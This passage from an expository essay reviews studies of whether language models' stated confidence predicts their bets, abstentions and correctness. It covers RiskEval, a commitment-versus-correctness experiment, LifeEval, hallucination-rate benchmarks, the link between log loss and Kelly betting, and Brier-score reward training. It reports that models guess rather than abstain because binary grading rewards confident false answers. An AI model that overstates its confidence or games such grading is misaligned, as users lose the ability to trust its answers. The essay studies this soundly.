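|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, confidence report and norms | 56% | 36% |
| Without the payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| Without the confidence report | 25% | 26% |
| Without the norms | 68% | 42% |

GPT-5 mini answered more than twice as many questions when it had to report its confidence. When it didn't have to, it made fewer mistakes but also declined many questions it would have got right. Stating a number seems to have helped the model recognize which questions it could answer correctly, which is hard to explain if its words and actions were unrelated.

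Even with the full prompt, the model didn't bet well. At the announced payoffs, its results work out to about 0.34 points per question, while answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 0.40. Stated confidence was also useful without the payoffs. When the researchers ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and kept the top 56%, 32% were wrong, slightly fewer than when the model chose which questions to answer. For the other two models in that comparison, the full prompt did better than the ranking.

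Zong and colleagues' most useful result for comparison with RiskEval came from changing the payoffs. In a version without the norms, they raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, which should have raised the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to 99.4%. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers went from 41.8% to 42.5%, so the larger penalty had little effect here too. But when they raised the reward for "I don't know" from 0.4 to 40 points, the share of wrong answers fell to 28.5%. The model declined 78% of the questions it would have got wrong, compared with 48% before.

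GPT-5 mini responded to the larger reward, but not by calculating expected points. When "I don't know" earns 40 points and a right answer earns 1, abstaining on every question gives the highest score. The model still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right. Mentioning a reward for abstaining may work more like a hint about what the user wants than like a payoff to maximise.

### Using confidence while ignoring the stakes

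The finding that models ignore a hundredfold penalty is compatible with other experiments in which confidence predicted when they abstain, because the two results concern different properties. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and always declines the ten it is least sure of, whether a wrong answer loses it 1 point or 100. Its confidence determines which questions it declines, so it would do perfectly in a test of whether confidence guides abstention, but it would fail RiskEval completely because the penalty has no effect on how many questions it declines.

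In Google DeepMind's four-phase abstention study, models abstained more as the required confidence rose, but the researchers told them the threshold directly. If a prompt says only that "a wrong answer loses 9 points", the model has to work out that the threshold is 90%, estimate its own chance of being right and compare the two. It can skip the first step if the prompt says "answer only if you are more than 90% sure". A modern model can easily do the calculation if it tries, but a prompt that asks for a best answer gives it little reason to.

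Some evidence supports this explanation. Moon describes a 2025 experiment in which Wu and colleagues gave leading models multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty grew, though not as often as they should have. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. If the models had lacked a usable sense of their own confidence, splitting the task shouldn't have helped much.

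However, models don't always follow a threshold even when they are told what it is. Moon simplified the task further for twelve versions of small open models by showing each model one of its own answers, the probability that the answer was right, and the threshold rule. The model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.04. It rose to 0.18 when Moon posed the same choice without a question or answer. These models seem to have had trouble with the comparison itself, especially when shown an answer.

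Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this comparison, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they were deciding whether to give their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points. They could apply the rule to a probability they were given, but hardly did so when they had to estimate the probability themselves.

The results also depend on the model. Moon notes that four leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more at higher thresholds, unlike most of the small ones. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, they still scored less than if they had abstained on every question. Moon also gave the small models the same questions with the rule stated either as a threshold or as point penalties. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions with the first wording and 24% with the second, so being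 told the threshold didn't make them more cautious. The prompt seems to matter more for GPT-5 mini, which hardly reacted to penalties in either RiskEval or I-CALM but did react to rewards for abstaining.

### Newer models

Most of these models are now old. Pal and colleagues tested none released after mid-2025, and RiskEval relied largely on small or inexpensive models from that year. Smolin and Wilder, writing in September 2026, included the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra. They had nine models make decisions in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts that asked for a probability or a decision.

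Some of these prompts put the same decision in different words. For example, one might tell the model to order a kidney test if the chance of disease is above 10%. Another might say that missing a case costs nine times as much as testing someone healthy. A third might offer a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. Anyone who cares only about the average result should act above 10% in all three. (All the thresholds in the experiment were between 5% and 33%.)

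These prompts were mathematically equivalent, but the wording changed how likely an event had to be before the weaker models acted on it. They often required a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. This fits the idea that following a threshold and responding to a penalty are different tasks for some models. In GPT-5.6 Terra the differences had largely disappeared, and it came closest to acting at the instructed threshold.

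The most capable models' stated probabilities also predicted their decisions well. Smolin and Wilder tried to predict each response from all of the model's other responses, and then from its stated probability alone. For the most capable models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together. This is nearly the opposite of what Pal and colleagues found on Metaculus, and it suggests that part of the gap between models' words and actions was a weakness of earlier models.

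This evidence doesn't settle whether the same models would now pass the earlier tests. Nobody showed them a market price that disagreed with their forecast, and their decisions were about patients, players and experiments, so they never had to choose between giving their own answer and admitting that they didn't know. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four leading models against a bookmaker on the tournament's 104 football matches. The models made similar predictions and couldn't beat the market, but they differed sharply in calibration and in how disciplined their betting was. So even among recent models, knowing what a model forecasts may not be enough to predict how it will bet.

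## Whether a model's confidence tracks being right

Like Ruth, the invented forecaster, a model can bet exactly in line with its confidence and still lose money. The most capable recent models seem to be getting better at acting on the probabilities they state, but this doesn't show that those probabilities are accurate. There is some evidence that they are a better guide to what a model will do than to whether it is right.

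### Committing an answer to a user

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) adapts an experiment on rodents. The animal smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right to indicate which is stronger. It then either waits for a delayed reward, betting its time that it chose correctly, or leaves and starts again.

In the version for language models, the model first answers a question. In a separate prompt, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct. Later it sees the question and answer again and decides whether to give the answer to a fictitious user or abstain, which changes the reply to "I don't know". The earlier prompts don't mention this decision, so the model can't adjust its rating to fit it.

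Kumaran tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B, all answering without writing out their reasoning. Each model answered factual questions with four options and harder science questions with ten, giving eight combinations of model and test. The models rated their confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and, separately, as a number from 0 to 100. The third measure was token-probability confidence, corrected by temperature scaling.

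For each measure, Kumaran calculated two AUROCs. The first is for how well the measure separates right answers from wrong ones, and the second is for how well it separates answers the model later committed to from those it withheld. The gap is the second AUROC minus the first.

| Measure of confidence | AUROC for correctness | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled scale | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 |
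| Token probabilities | 0.62–0.80 | +0.018 |

Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right and a considerably better guide to what the model would do with it. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well. (The median for numbers leaves out one combination in which Gemma 4 answered "100" more than 98% of the time.)

The decision prompt told models that it was "better to be safe than sorry", but the pattern was much the same when Kumaran removed the cautious wording. In every combination, the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

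### Two explanations of the gap

A gap like this can arise even when a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that 5 of Ruth's ten claims at 50% had come true, 7 of the ten at 70% and 9 of the ten at 90%. Her AUROC for truth would be only 0.71, because calibration doesn't tell her which of the 70% claims will fail. If she then bet on every claim at 70% or above and declined the rest, her confidence would predict her bets perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Her gap would be +0.29, larger than any median in the table.

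Kumaran therefore compares two accounts, both of which predict a gap. In the truth-only account, stated confidence is a noisy estimate of whether the answer is right, and the model abstains when the estimate falls below a threshold. In the commitment account, stated confidence is such an estimate plus a readiness to commit that is unrelated to correctness.

To distinguish the truth-only account from the commitment account, Kumaran removed from stated confidence whatever it shared with token probabilities, the best available measure of the evidence for an answer. Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicted stated confidence from token-probability confidence, then kept only the difference between the actual and predicted ratings. If the line predicts 70% and the model says 85%, the remainder is +15 points. Kumaran argues that on the truth-only account, the remainder is just noise and should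 predict nothing. On the commitment account, it should predict the model's decision but not whether the answer is correct.

For the labelled scale, the part of stated confidence not shared with token probabilities predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). The part of token probabilities not shared with stated confidence predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). So the token probabilities contained information about correctness that the ratings lacked, while the information found only in the ratings had no consistent connection with correctness.

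The commitment account predicts this result, but an ordinary mistaken belief could also produce it. The test assumes that noise enters only when the model states its rating. An earlier error, in the model's estimate of its own chances, will affect both the rating and the decision. For example, a model that overrates its memory for chemists will give those answers high ratings and commit them too readily, without being right any more often. Subtracting the token probabilities would then leave a remainder that predicts the decision but not correctness, even though the model has only misjudged what it knows.

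Kumaran accepts that an estimate needn't be accurate to count as confidence, so the disagreement is partly about what to call confidence. The experiment does show that a model's rating and its later decision share something that isn't knowledge about the answer. Some of this may come from the prompts, since the rating and the decision both follow a prompt that shows the question with the model's answer already filled in, whereas the token probabilities are taken as the model answers.

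Kumaran also applied a simple classifier to Gemma 4's internal activity just after an answer, before any mention of abstaining. It predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and the answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. When the classifier used activity from the end of the question, before the answer, its AUROC for the decision was only 0.68. Something close to a decision therefore seems to form once the answer is in place. The gap between 0.94 and 0.66 is partly to be expected, because the decision comes from the model's own processing, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have.

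Steering gave some causal evidence that Gemma 4's confidence affects whether it abstains. Kumaran found the direction in the model's activity that distinguished high confidence ratings from low ones, and removed the part it shared with the corresponding direction for token probabilities. Pushing the activity toward low confidence along the remaining direction made Gemma abstain more. Pushing it the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma already rarely abstained. The part specific to token probabilities also affected abstention, so neither signal controls the decision alone.

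The gap also appeared in models that reason at length before answering. Kumaran tested four of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, on four sets of questions, and their accuracy ranged from 7% to 94%. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16.

The cause of the gap is harder to identify in these models. Michael and colleagues warn that token probabilities are less informative once a model has written out its reasoning. Kumaran could obtain them for only seven combinations, and in four of these they were worse than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Subtracting such a weak measure of the evidence doesn't remove much, so the test that favoured the commitment account can't be relied on here. The reasoning models also had their own reasoning in context both when they rated an answer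 and when they decided whether to commit to it. Hedging in that reasoning would presumably lower the rating and make commitment less likely, whether or not the answer was right.

### When a bet repeats what the model said

These results change what a betting test can prove. Suppose a model rates 100 answers at 90% and then pays 80 cents per answer for a contract that returns $1 if the answer is right. The purchases are some evidence that the model meant the 90%. But if only 70 of the answers are right, the model loses $10, and the purchases were no better than the ratings at predicting this, because whatever inflated the ratings also made the model willing to buy. The bet and the rating may both measure the same readiness to commit to an answer.

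A bet that repeats a person's stated confidence is less of a worry if the question is only what that person believes. Ramsey thought that a belief was a readiness to act, so such a bet would be what he was looking for. It is a problem for anyone who wants to use the bet to decide whether to trust the answer. Agreement between a model's words and its bets can show that the words are connected to what the model does, but it can't replace checking the answers.

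Applying these results to bets requires some caution, because Kumaran's models faced no price and no penalty, only the possibility that a user would see a wrong answer. A stated price might make a model estimate its chances more carefully than a plain choice between answering and abstaining does. But committing to an answer has the same form as accepting a bet at an unstated price, and there is no obvious reason why stating the price would make the two readings differ.

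### Too sure on hard questions

If bets can't verify a model's confidence, the remaining option is to compare that confidence with an answer key. The calibration study by Michael and colleagues tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 and found that they were overconfident by 9 percentage points on average. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%, but all except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and school reading questions, which were easy for them.

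Test sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which little else changes. They told a model a person's sex and an age the person had reached. The model had to guess the person's age at death and say how likely its guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so researchers can check the model's answer without waiting for outcomes or averaging over many questions.

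| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Between the narrowest and the widest margin, the actual probability rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect.

Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation for the resemblance, one that psychologists have also offered for people and that doesn't require models to share human vanity. Making a task harder lowers accuracy directly, but it lowers confidence only as far as the person or model notices the change. If confidence is a noisy signal, it will stay closer to the middle than accuracy does, which looks like overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones. Similarly, a thermometer that moved only half as far as it should would read too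 high in winter and too low in summer.

Overconfidence also differed a great deal between models. Averaged over all of LifeEval, the five reasoning models' stated confidence was 53.5%, and their guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right. For the six models without extended reasoning, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grew with each point of difficulty, where a value of 1 means roughly that confidence does not change with difficulty. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the others 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. Its stated confidence averaged about 80% and hardly changed whether the margin was one year or twenty.

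So the best models of 2025 were close to calibrated on this task. LifeEval is a favourable case, however, because it is obvious from the prompt that guessing a stranger's age at death to within a year is hard. The wording of a trivia question often doesn't show how hard it is, and a model that has learned something false may be confident in a wrong answer. The life tables may also have been in the models' training data, as Michael and colleagues point out, although memorising them should have improved both the guesses and the confidence.

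Questions about the future avoid the problem of memorised answers. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five leading models of late 2025 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all settled after the models' training data ended. The models answered 64% to 69% of them correctly. When they were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time, depending on the model. A calibrated forecaster would have been wrong less than 10% of the time.

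Some of the other figures in Nel's study are less reliable. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50% in all but one of its forecasts, although only 40% of the events happened. It was probably giving its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so a confident "no" would have been counted as a confident "yes". That would explain how GPT-5.2 could have a calibration error of 0.395 while getting 65% of the answers right. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse depends heavily on that calibration error.

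Average confidence minus accuracy is a safer comparison, because Nel's figures for average confidence count a 10% forecast as 90% confidence in "no". By that measure, GPT-5.2 was overconfident by about 15 points, Qwen3 by 16 and Claude Opus 4.5 by less than 5. The overconfidence is real, but the study doesn't show that reasoning caused it. All five models are also now about a year old.

### A hundred open conjectures

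The hard–easy effect should be at its worst on problems that nobody has solved. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They told the model to choose conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. It gave a probability for each in August 2026 and then worked on them until the start of September.

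The researchers later excluded 13 of the problems. Eight had been solved before the model gave its forecasts, and five were badly stated, including two that the model "solved" only because the wording left out a necessary condition. Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine, with proofs or counterexamples that the researchers checked by computer. Settling nine open conjectures in three weeks is a considerable achievement, but the model's forecasts implied about 54. Its average stated chance of success was 0.617, and its success rate was 0.103.

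| Stated probability | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

If the model had bought a $1 contract on each problem at its own stated probability, it would have spent about $54 and got back $9. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

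The forecasts' ranking of the problems was more useful than the probabilities themselves. The AUROC was 0.714, and a mathematician who had the model attempt only the 17 problems rated at 75% or higher would have got four of the nine solutions with a fifth of the attempts. With only nine successes, the AUROC is very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.91, which is too narrow because the results were not all independent. One argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

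When a model picks the problems it rates itself most likely to solve, it tends to pick ones where its estimate is too high, which can inflate the gap between forecast and result. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems and the model has a 10% chance of solving each. Its estimates also average 10%, but they are noisy, so it gives 60% to 20 of the problems and about 9% to the rest. If researchers test it only on those 20, it will solve about two and appear overconfident by 50 percentage points, even though its estimates are right on average across all 1,000.

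Selection doesn't make the forecasts any less wrong, however. In the invented example, the model is still right only 10% of the time when it says "60%", whereas a model calibrated in Dawid's sense would be right 60% of the time on those problems no matter who had picked them. Selection does prevent us from generalizing from these 87 problems to open problems as a whole. Khaitan and colleagues never saw a forecast below 50%, so the model may have been quite accurate about the conjectures it thought it couldn't solve. They also didn't fix the amount of work per problem, which makes it less clear what the model was forecasting.

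The failures suggest that the model's confidence came from mistaking a plausible reduction for a full proof, which Khaitan and colleagues say it did repeatedly. For example, it reduced the problem it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it could not prove. Mathematicians make this mistake too, and the researchers note that people often spend years on problems with no end in sight. But they didn't ask any mathematicians to forecast the same 87 problems, so the study doesn't show whether a human expert would have done better.

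### How often models guess

The newest models have had little time to attract calibration studies, but there are recent figures on how often they give a wrong answer when they could have abstained. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge run by an independent benchmarking company. It divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

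guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, at maximum reasoning effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

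The first figure means that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, not that 59% of its answers were wrong. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. Opus 5.5 got about 65% of all the questions right, judging by its other scores. If GPT-6.2 Astra did at least as well, it gave wrong answers to at most 59% of the remaining 35%, or about a fifth of the test, and at most a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

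Argon got about 48% of the questions right and, by the same calculation, only about 2% wrong. It attempted roughly half the questions and was right on about 96% of those. Carbon attempted more, about 63%, and was right on about 93% of them.

A low guessing rate doesn't prove that a model is calibrated. The test doesn't compare probabilities with outcomes, so Argon could attach "99% sure" or "60% sure" to every answer without changing its rate. A model can also lower its rate by declining questions at random, which takes no information about its own accuracy. A model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right has a rate of 100%, because its 40 errors are the only questions it didn't answer correctly. If it instead declines 20 at random, 12 of which it would have got right, it has 48 right answers, 32 wrong ones and 20 blanks. Its rate falls to 32/52, or 62%, although 40% of the answers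 it gives are still wrong.

A model that declines every question gets a perfect rate of zero. In September the lowest rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the earlier version of the test, was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small can't store many of the facts on the test, and it probably declined most of the questions.

A high guessing rate also does not prove overconfidence. A model that gives its answer a 40% chance of being right may still answer, because calibration does not require a minimum level of confidence. If it does this often and is right 40% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated and has a high guessing rate. The rate depends both on how well the model estimates its own accuracy and on its confidence threshold for answering.

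The choice of threshold mattered a lot in September. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a guessing rate of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra also answered 63% of all questions correctly, against Argon's 50%. On Artificial Analysis' net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, GPT-6 Astra scored 43 and Argon 42.

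That score amounts to a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer. With no penalty, GPT-6 Astra would have been clearly ahead. If each wrong answer had cost 9 points, the same answers would have earned Argon about −18 per 100 questions and GPT-6 Astra about −107. Neither result is good, since abstaining throughout would score zero, but only one of them is a disaster. (Argon's fall from 15% to 4% between September and October doesn't show that the model improved. As Artificial Analysis (2026) explains, the company had removed some questions from the test, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong.)

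Argon's October results are still good evidence of discrimination. If it had declined half the questions at random, its 96% accuracy on the rest would imply about the same accuracy on the whole test. That is very unlikely, because the best accuracy the company listed for any model at about that time was 68%. Argon must have had some way of distinguishing the questions it could answer. To measure how well it did this, we would need its answers to the questions it declined. Zong and colleagues got these answers from GPT-5 mini by making it guess after each "I don't know". Without the same step for Argon, we can't tell whether it declined only questions it would have got wrong or also many it would have got right.

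The term "hallucination rate" can mislead. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's rate as 4.2% and later that day as 2%, while Artificial Analysis put it at 51%. Figures so far apart can't be measures of the same thing, and a reader who saw only OpenAI's number might conclude that the model almost never guesses.

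## Whether a stake means anything to a model

A language model may have no reason to hold back from guessing. A person who loses a $10 bet has $10 less, but when a researcher tells a model that it has lost 10 coins, the only change is an extra sentence in the prompt. The model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds) stay the same, and the loss doesn't carry over to its next conversation. A critic can therefore object that a model's bet is just more text, no harder to produce than the confident words it is supposed to check.

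If so, the hundredfold penalty in RiskEval was no real loss to the models that ignored it, and the models that staked more LLMCoin on their surer predictions may only have been imitating people who gamble. But the objection assumes that a bet is informative only when the bettor can lose something, and people's bets give some reason to doubt that.

### Play money and real money

In the early 2000s Emile Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, a play-money prediction market. He recalls in the Jewish World Review that he challenged the economist Justin Wolfers to bet that real-money markets made better forecasts. Wolfers staked a bottle of California wine against a French one, and they settled the bet with a study.

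Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared NewsFutures with TradeSports, an Irish exchange where people bet their own money. They recorded each market's last price before noon on game day for 208 American football games in the autumn of 2003. A contract paid 100 if its team won.

| | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the favourite | 65.1 | 65.6 |
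| Favourites that won | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Average price of the losing team | 43.9 | 43.6 |

Both markets were well calibrated on average, and neither was reliably more accurate. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest. Siemroth notes that the prices placed 6th and 8th out of almost 2,000 entrants.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people a better reason to look for information. But a rich trader can move a real-money price even if she inherited her wealth, whereas traders on NewsFutures could get rich in play money only by forecasting well. Some had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance. In a comment that Econlib (2017) reprinted, Servan-Schreiber still maintained that there was very little evidence that real money was superior. He wasn't a neutral judge, because he had run a play-money market.

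In *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets*, Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets for events outside sport. This fits the explanation in the 2004 study. Any football fan can look up injuries, recent results and bookmakers' odds for free, so a play-money trader can do well without much research. When the relevant facts are harder to find, people may be more willing to look for them if they can win real money.

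The NewsFutures traders also had something to gain. The richest could bid for monthly prizes worth a few hundred dollars, and others presumably enjoyed being right. The study therefore shows that people can forecast well without risking money. It doesn't show that they can do so without caring how they do in the game, and no one has shown that a model cares about its rank in such a game.

Play money also had an effect that didn't depend on anyone's feelings. A trader who lost it had less to spend on the next game, so she had less influence on the price. A stake can therefore affect how a system behaves if something later depends on who won, as happens when a language model is trained.

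### Every next word is a wager

Language models first learn by predicting text. Training adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty and the change to the weights are small if the model gave the token a probability of 80%, and much larger if it gave 2%.

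This is equivalent to gambling. Suppose a gambler divides all her wealth among the possible next words, and a bookmaker pays m dollars for every dollar on the word that comes and keeps the rest. If she starts with $1 and the fractions she puts on the words that come are b₁, b₂ and so on up to bₙ, her wealth after n words is

Sₙ = (m × b₁)(m × b₂) … (m × bₙ).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

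log Sₙ = n log m − (−log b₁ − log b₂ − … − log bₙ).

If the fractions are a model's probabilities, the part in brackets is its total log loss. The other part, n log m, depends only on the odds. Anything that lowers the loss therefore raises the logarithm of the gambler's wealth by exactly the same amount. (If the odds differ from word to word, the logarithms of the odds on the words that came replace n log m.)

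An invented language has only two words, "tick" and "tock", and a winning bet on either pays $2 for every dollar staked. The text is "tick tock", and the gambler starts with $1.

| Word that came | Fraction bet on it | Wealth afterwards | Log loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| tick | 0.8 | $1.60 | 0.32 |
| tock | 0.3 | $0.96 | 1.74 |

Her total loss is 2.06 bits (the unit when logarithms are to base 2). The odds contribute 1 bit per word, or 2 bits in total, and 2 − 2.06 = −0.06, which is the logarithm of 0.96. A gambler who knew nothing and always split her money evenly would have lost exactly 2 bits and still have her dollar.

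The gambler does best in the long run by betting her true credences, a strategy based on the Kelly criterion. If "tick" comes 80% of the time and she always puts 80% of her money on it, her wealth grows by about 21% per word. If she puts 99% on it, her wealth shrinks by about 21% per word, because she loses nearly all her money whenever "tock" comes. Log loss penalizes a model for overconfidence about the next word in the same way.

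Thomas Cover and Roger King used the equivalence in the other direction in 1978, to measure how predictable English is to people. Claude Shannon had earlier asked people to guess a text letter by letter and counted their guesses, but a correct first guess doesn't show how sure the guesser was. Cover and King had people bet on the next letter instead. A winning bet paid 27 times the stake, because there were 27 possible symbols, counting the space. To get their estimate, they divided the logarithm of final wealth by the number of letters and subtracted the result from log 27 (Tune 2013, *Information Theory*). For the book *Jefferson the Virginian*, this came to 1.34 bits per letter.

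At 1.34 bits, the players in effect put about 40% of their money on the right letter, compared with 4% for blind betting, and their wealth grew almost elevenfold with each letter. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives Cover and King's figure as 1.25 bits and Shannon's range as 0.6 to 1.3. The gambling figure is an upper bound on the entropy of English, because any misjudgement by the players makes English look less predictable than it is. For example, betting too much on rare letters, as racetrack bettors do on long shots, raises the figure.

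### Betting on words and betting on truth

A bad bet on the next word in training changes the model that made it, so the objection that a model has nothing to lose is wrong there. But the bet is about which word comes next in a text, and what the text says may be false.

Suppose 70% of the documents that mention a legend repeat it and 30% correct it. A gambler betting on what each document says makes the most money by putting 70% of her stake on the legend being repeated, even if she has excellent evidence that it is false. Training on those documents likewise rewards a model for giving the legend a probability of 70%.

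Good bets on words can also produce false statements even when every training document is true. A model writes by drawing words at random, roughly in proportion to its bets. If its training text never mentioned someone's birthday, a sensible gambler would spread her money evenly over all 365 dates. Those bets are perfectly calibrated, but a model that makes them and then writes down one date at random will be wrong 364 times in 365. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves a general result for arbitrary facts. After this first stage of training, the rate of false answers should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The number of facts seen once is a good guide to how many the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions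 wrong.

A model's bet on the next word is sometimes also a bet on the truth. In a multiple-choice test, the next token is the letter of an answer, and texts that give answers usually give the right one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI's result that GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions after learning to predict text, and less so after further training. It also explains why a model should be well calibrated at the earlier stage. If the model's high probabilities were all too high, scaling them down would reduce its log loss, so training should already have lowered them.

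### A grade that rewards guessing

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a reward more likely. The reward is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This is a stake on the truth, but a poor one. As in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, guessing earns more on average than not answering, even when the model is only 1% sure.

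Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. One outputs "I don't know" for the rest and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 4 of the remaining 40 right, and scores 64 with 36 false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* checked ten popular tests of language models, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5 mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

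Test scores also affect models that never train on the tests, because developers use them to choose data, methods and which model to release. Kalai and colleagues illustrated this by having four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, so a developer judged on accuracy alone would have a reason to leave this check out. The developer has something to lose, and the penalty affects the model through the developer's choices. This is a plausible account of why models guess, though Kalai and colleagues didn't retrain any model to test it.

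### Paying for accurate confidence

If a reward for right answers encourages guessing, developers could also reward a model for knowing how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give an answer and a confidence q. A right answer earned 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earned −q², which is the usual reward minus the squared error of the Brier score. If the model's answer has a chance c of being right, the expected reward is

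c² − (q − c)².

The model gets the highest reward by stating q = c. That reward is c², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it could have rewarded the model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for an honest one. An honest answer at 50% confidence would have received 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would have received 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a rule whose penalties have a limit can avoid this problem.

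They trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions, both from another third and neither from the rest, so that the model would sometimes lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, calibration error |
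|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond predicting text | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that claimed to be 100% sure every time would get the figures in the middle row, since 0.37 is the gap between 63% and 100%, and 0.46 is the gap between 53.9% and 100%. Its stated confidence would not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding the scoring rule lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and made stated confidence informative. In a separate experiment with mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was almost the same (72.7% against 72.9%).

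The reward affected calibration much more than the instructions did. When Damani and colleagues only prompted the model trained on right answers to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the scoring rule had an error of only 0.09, even when they told it to skip that analysis.

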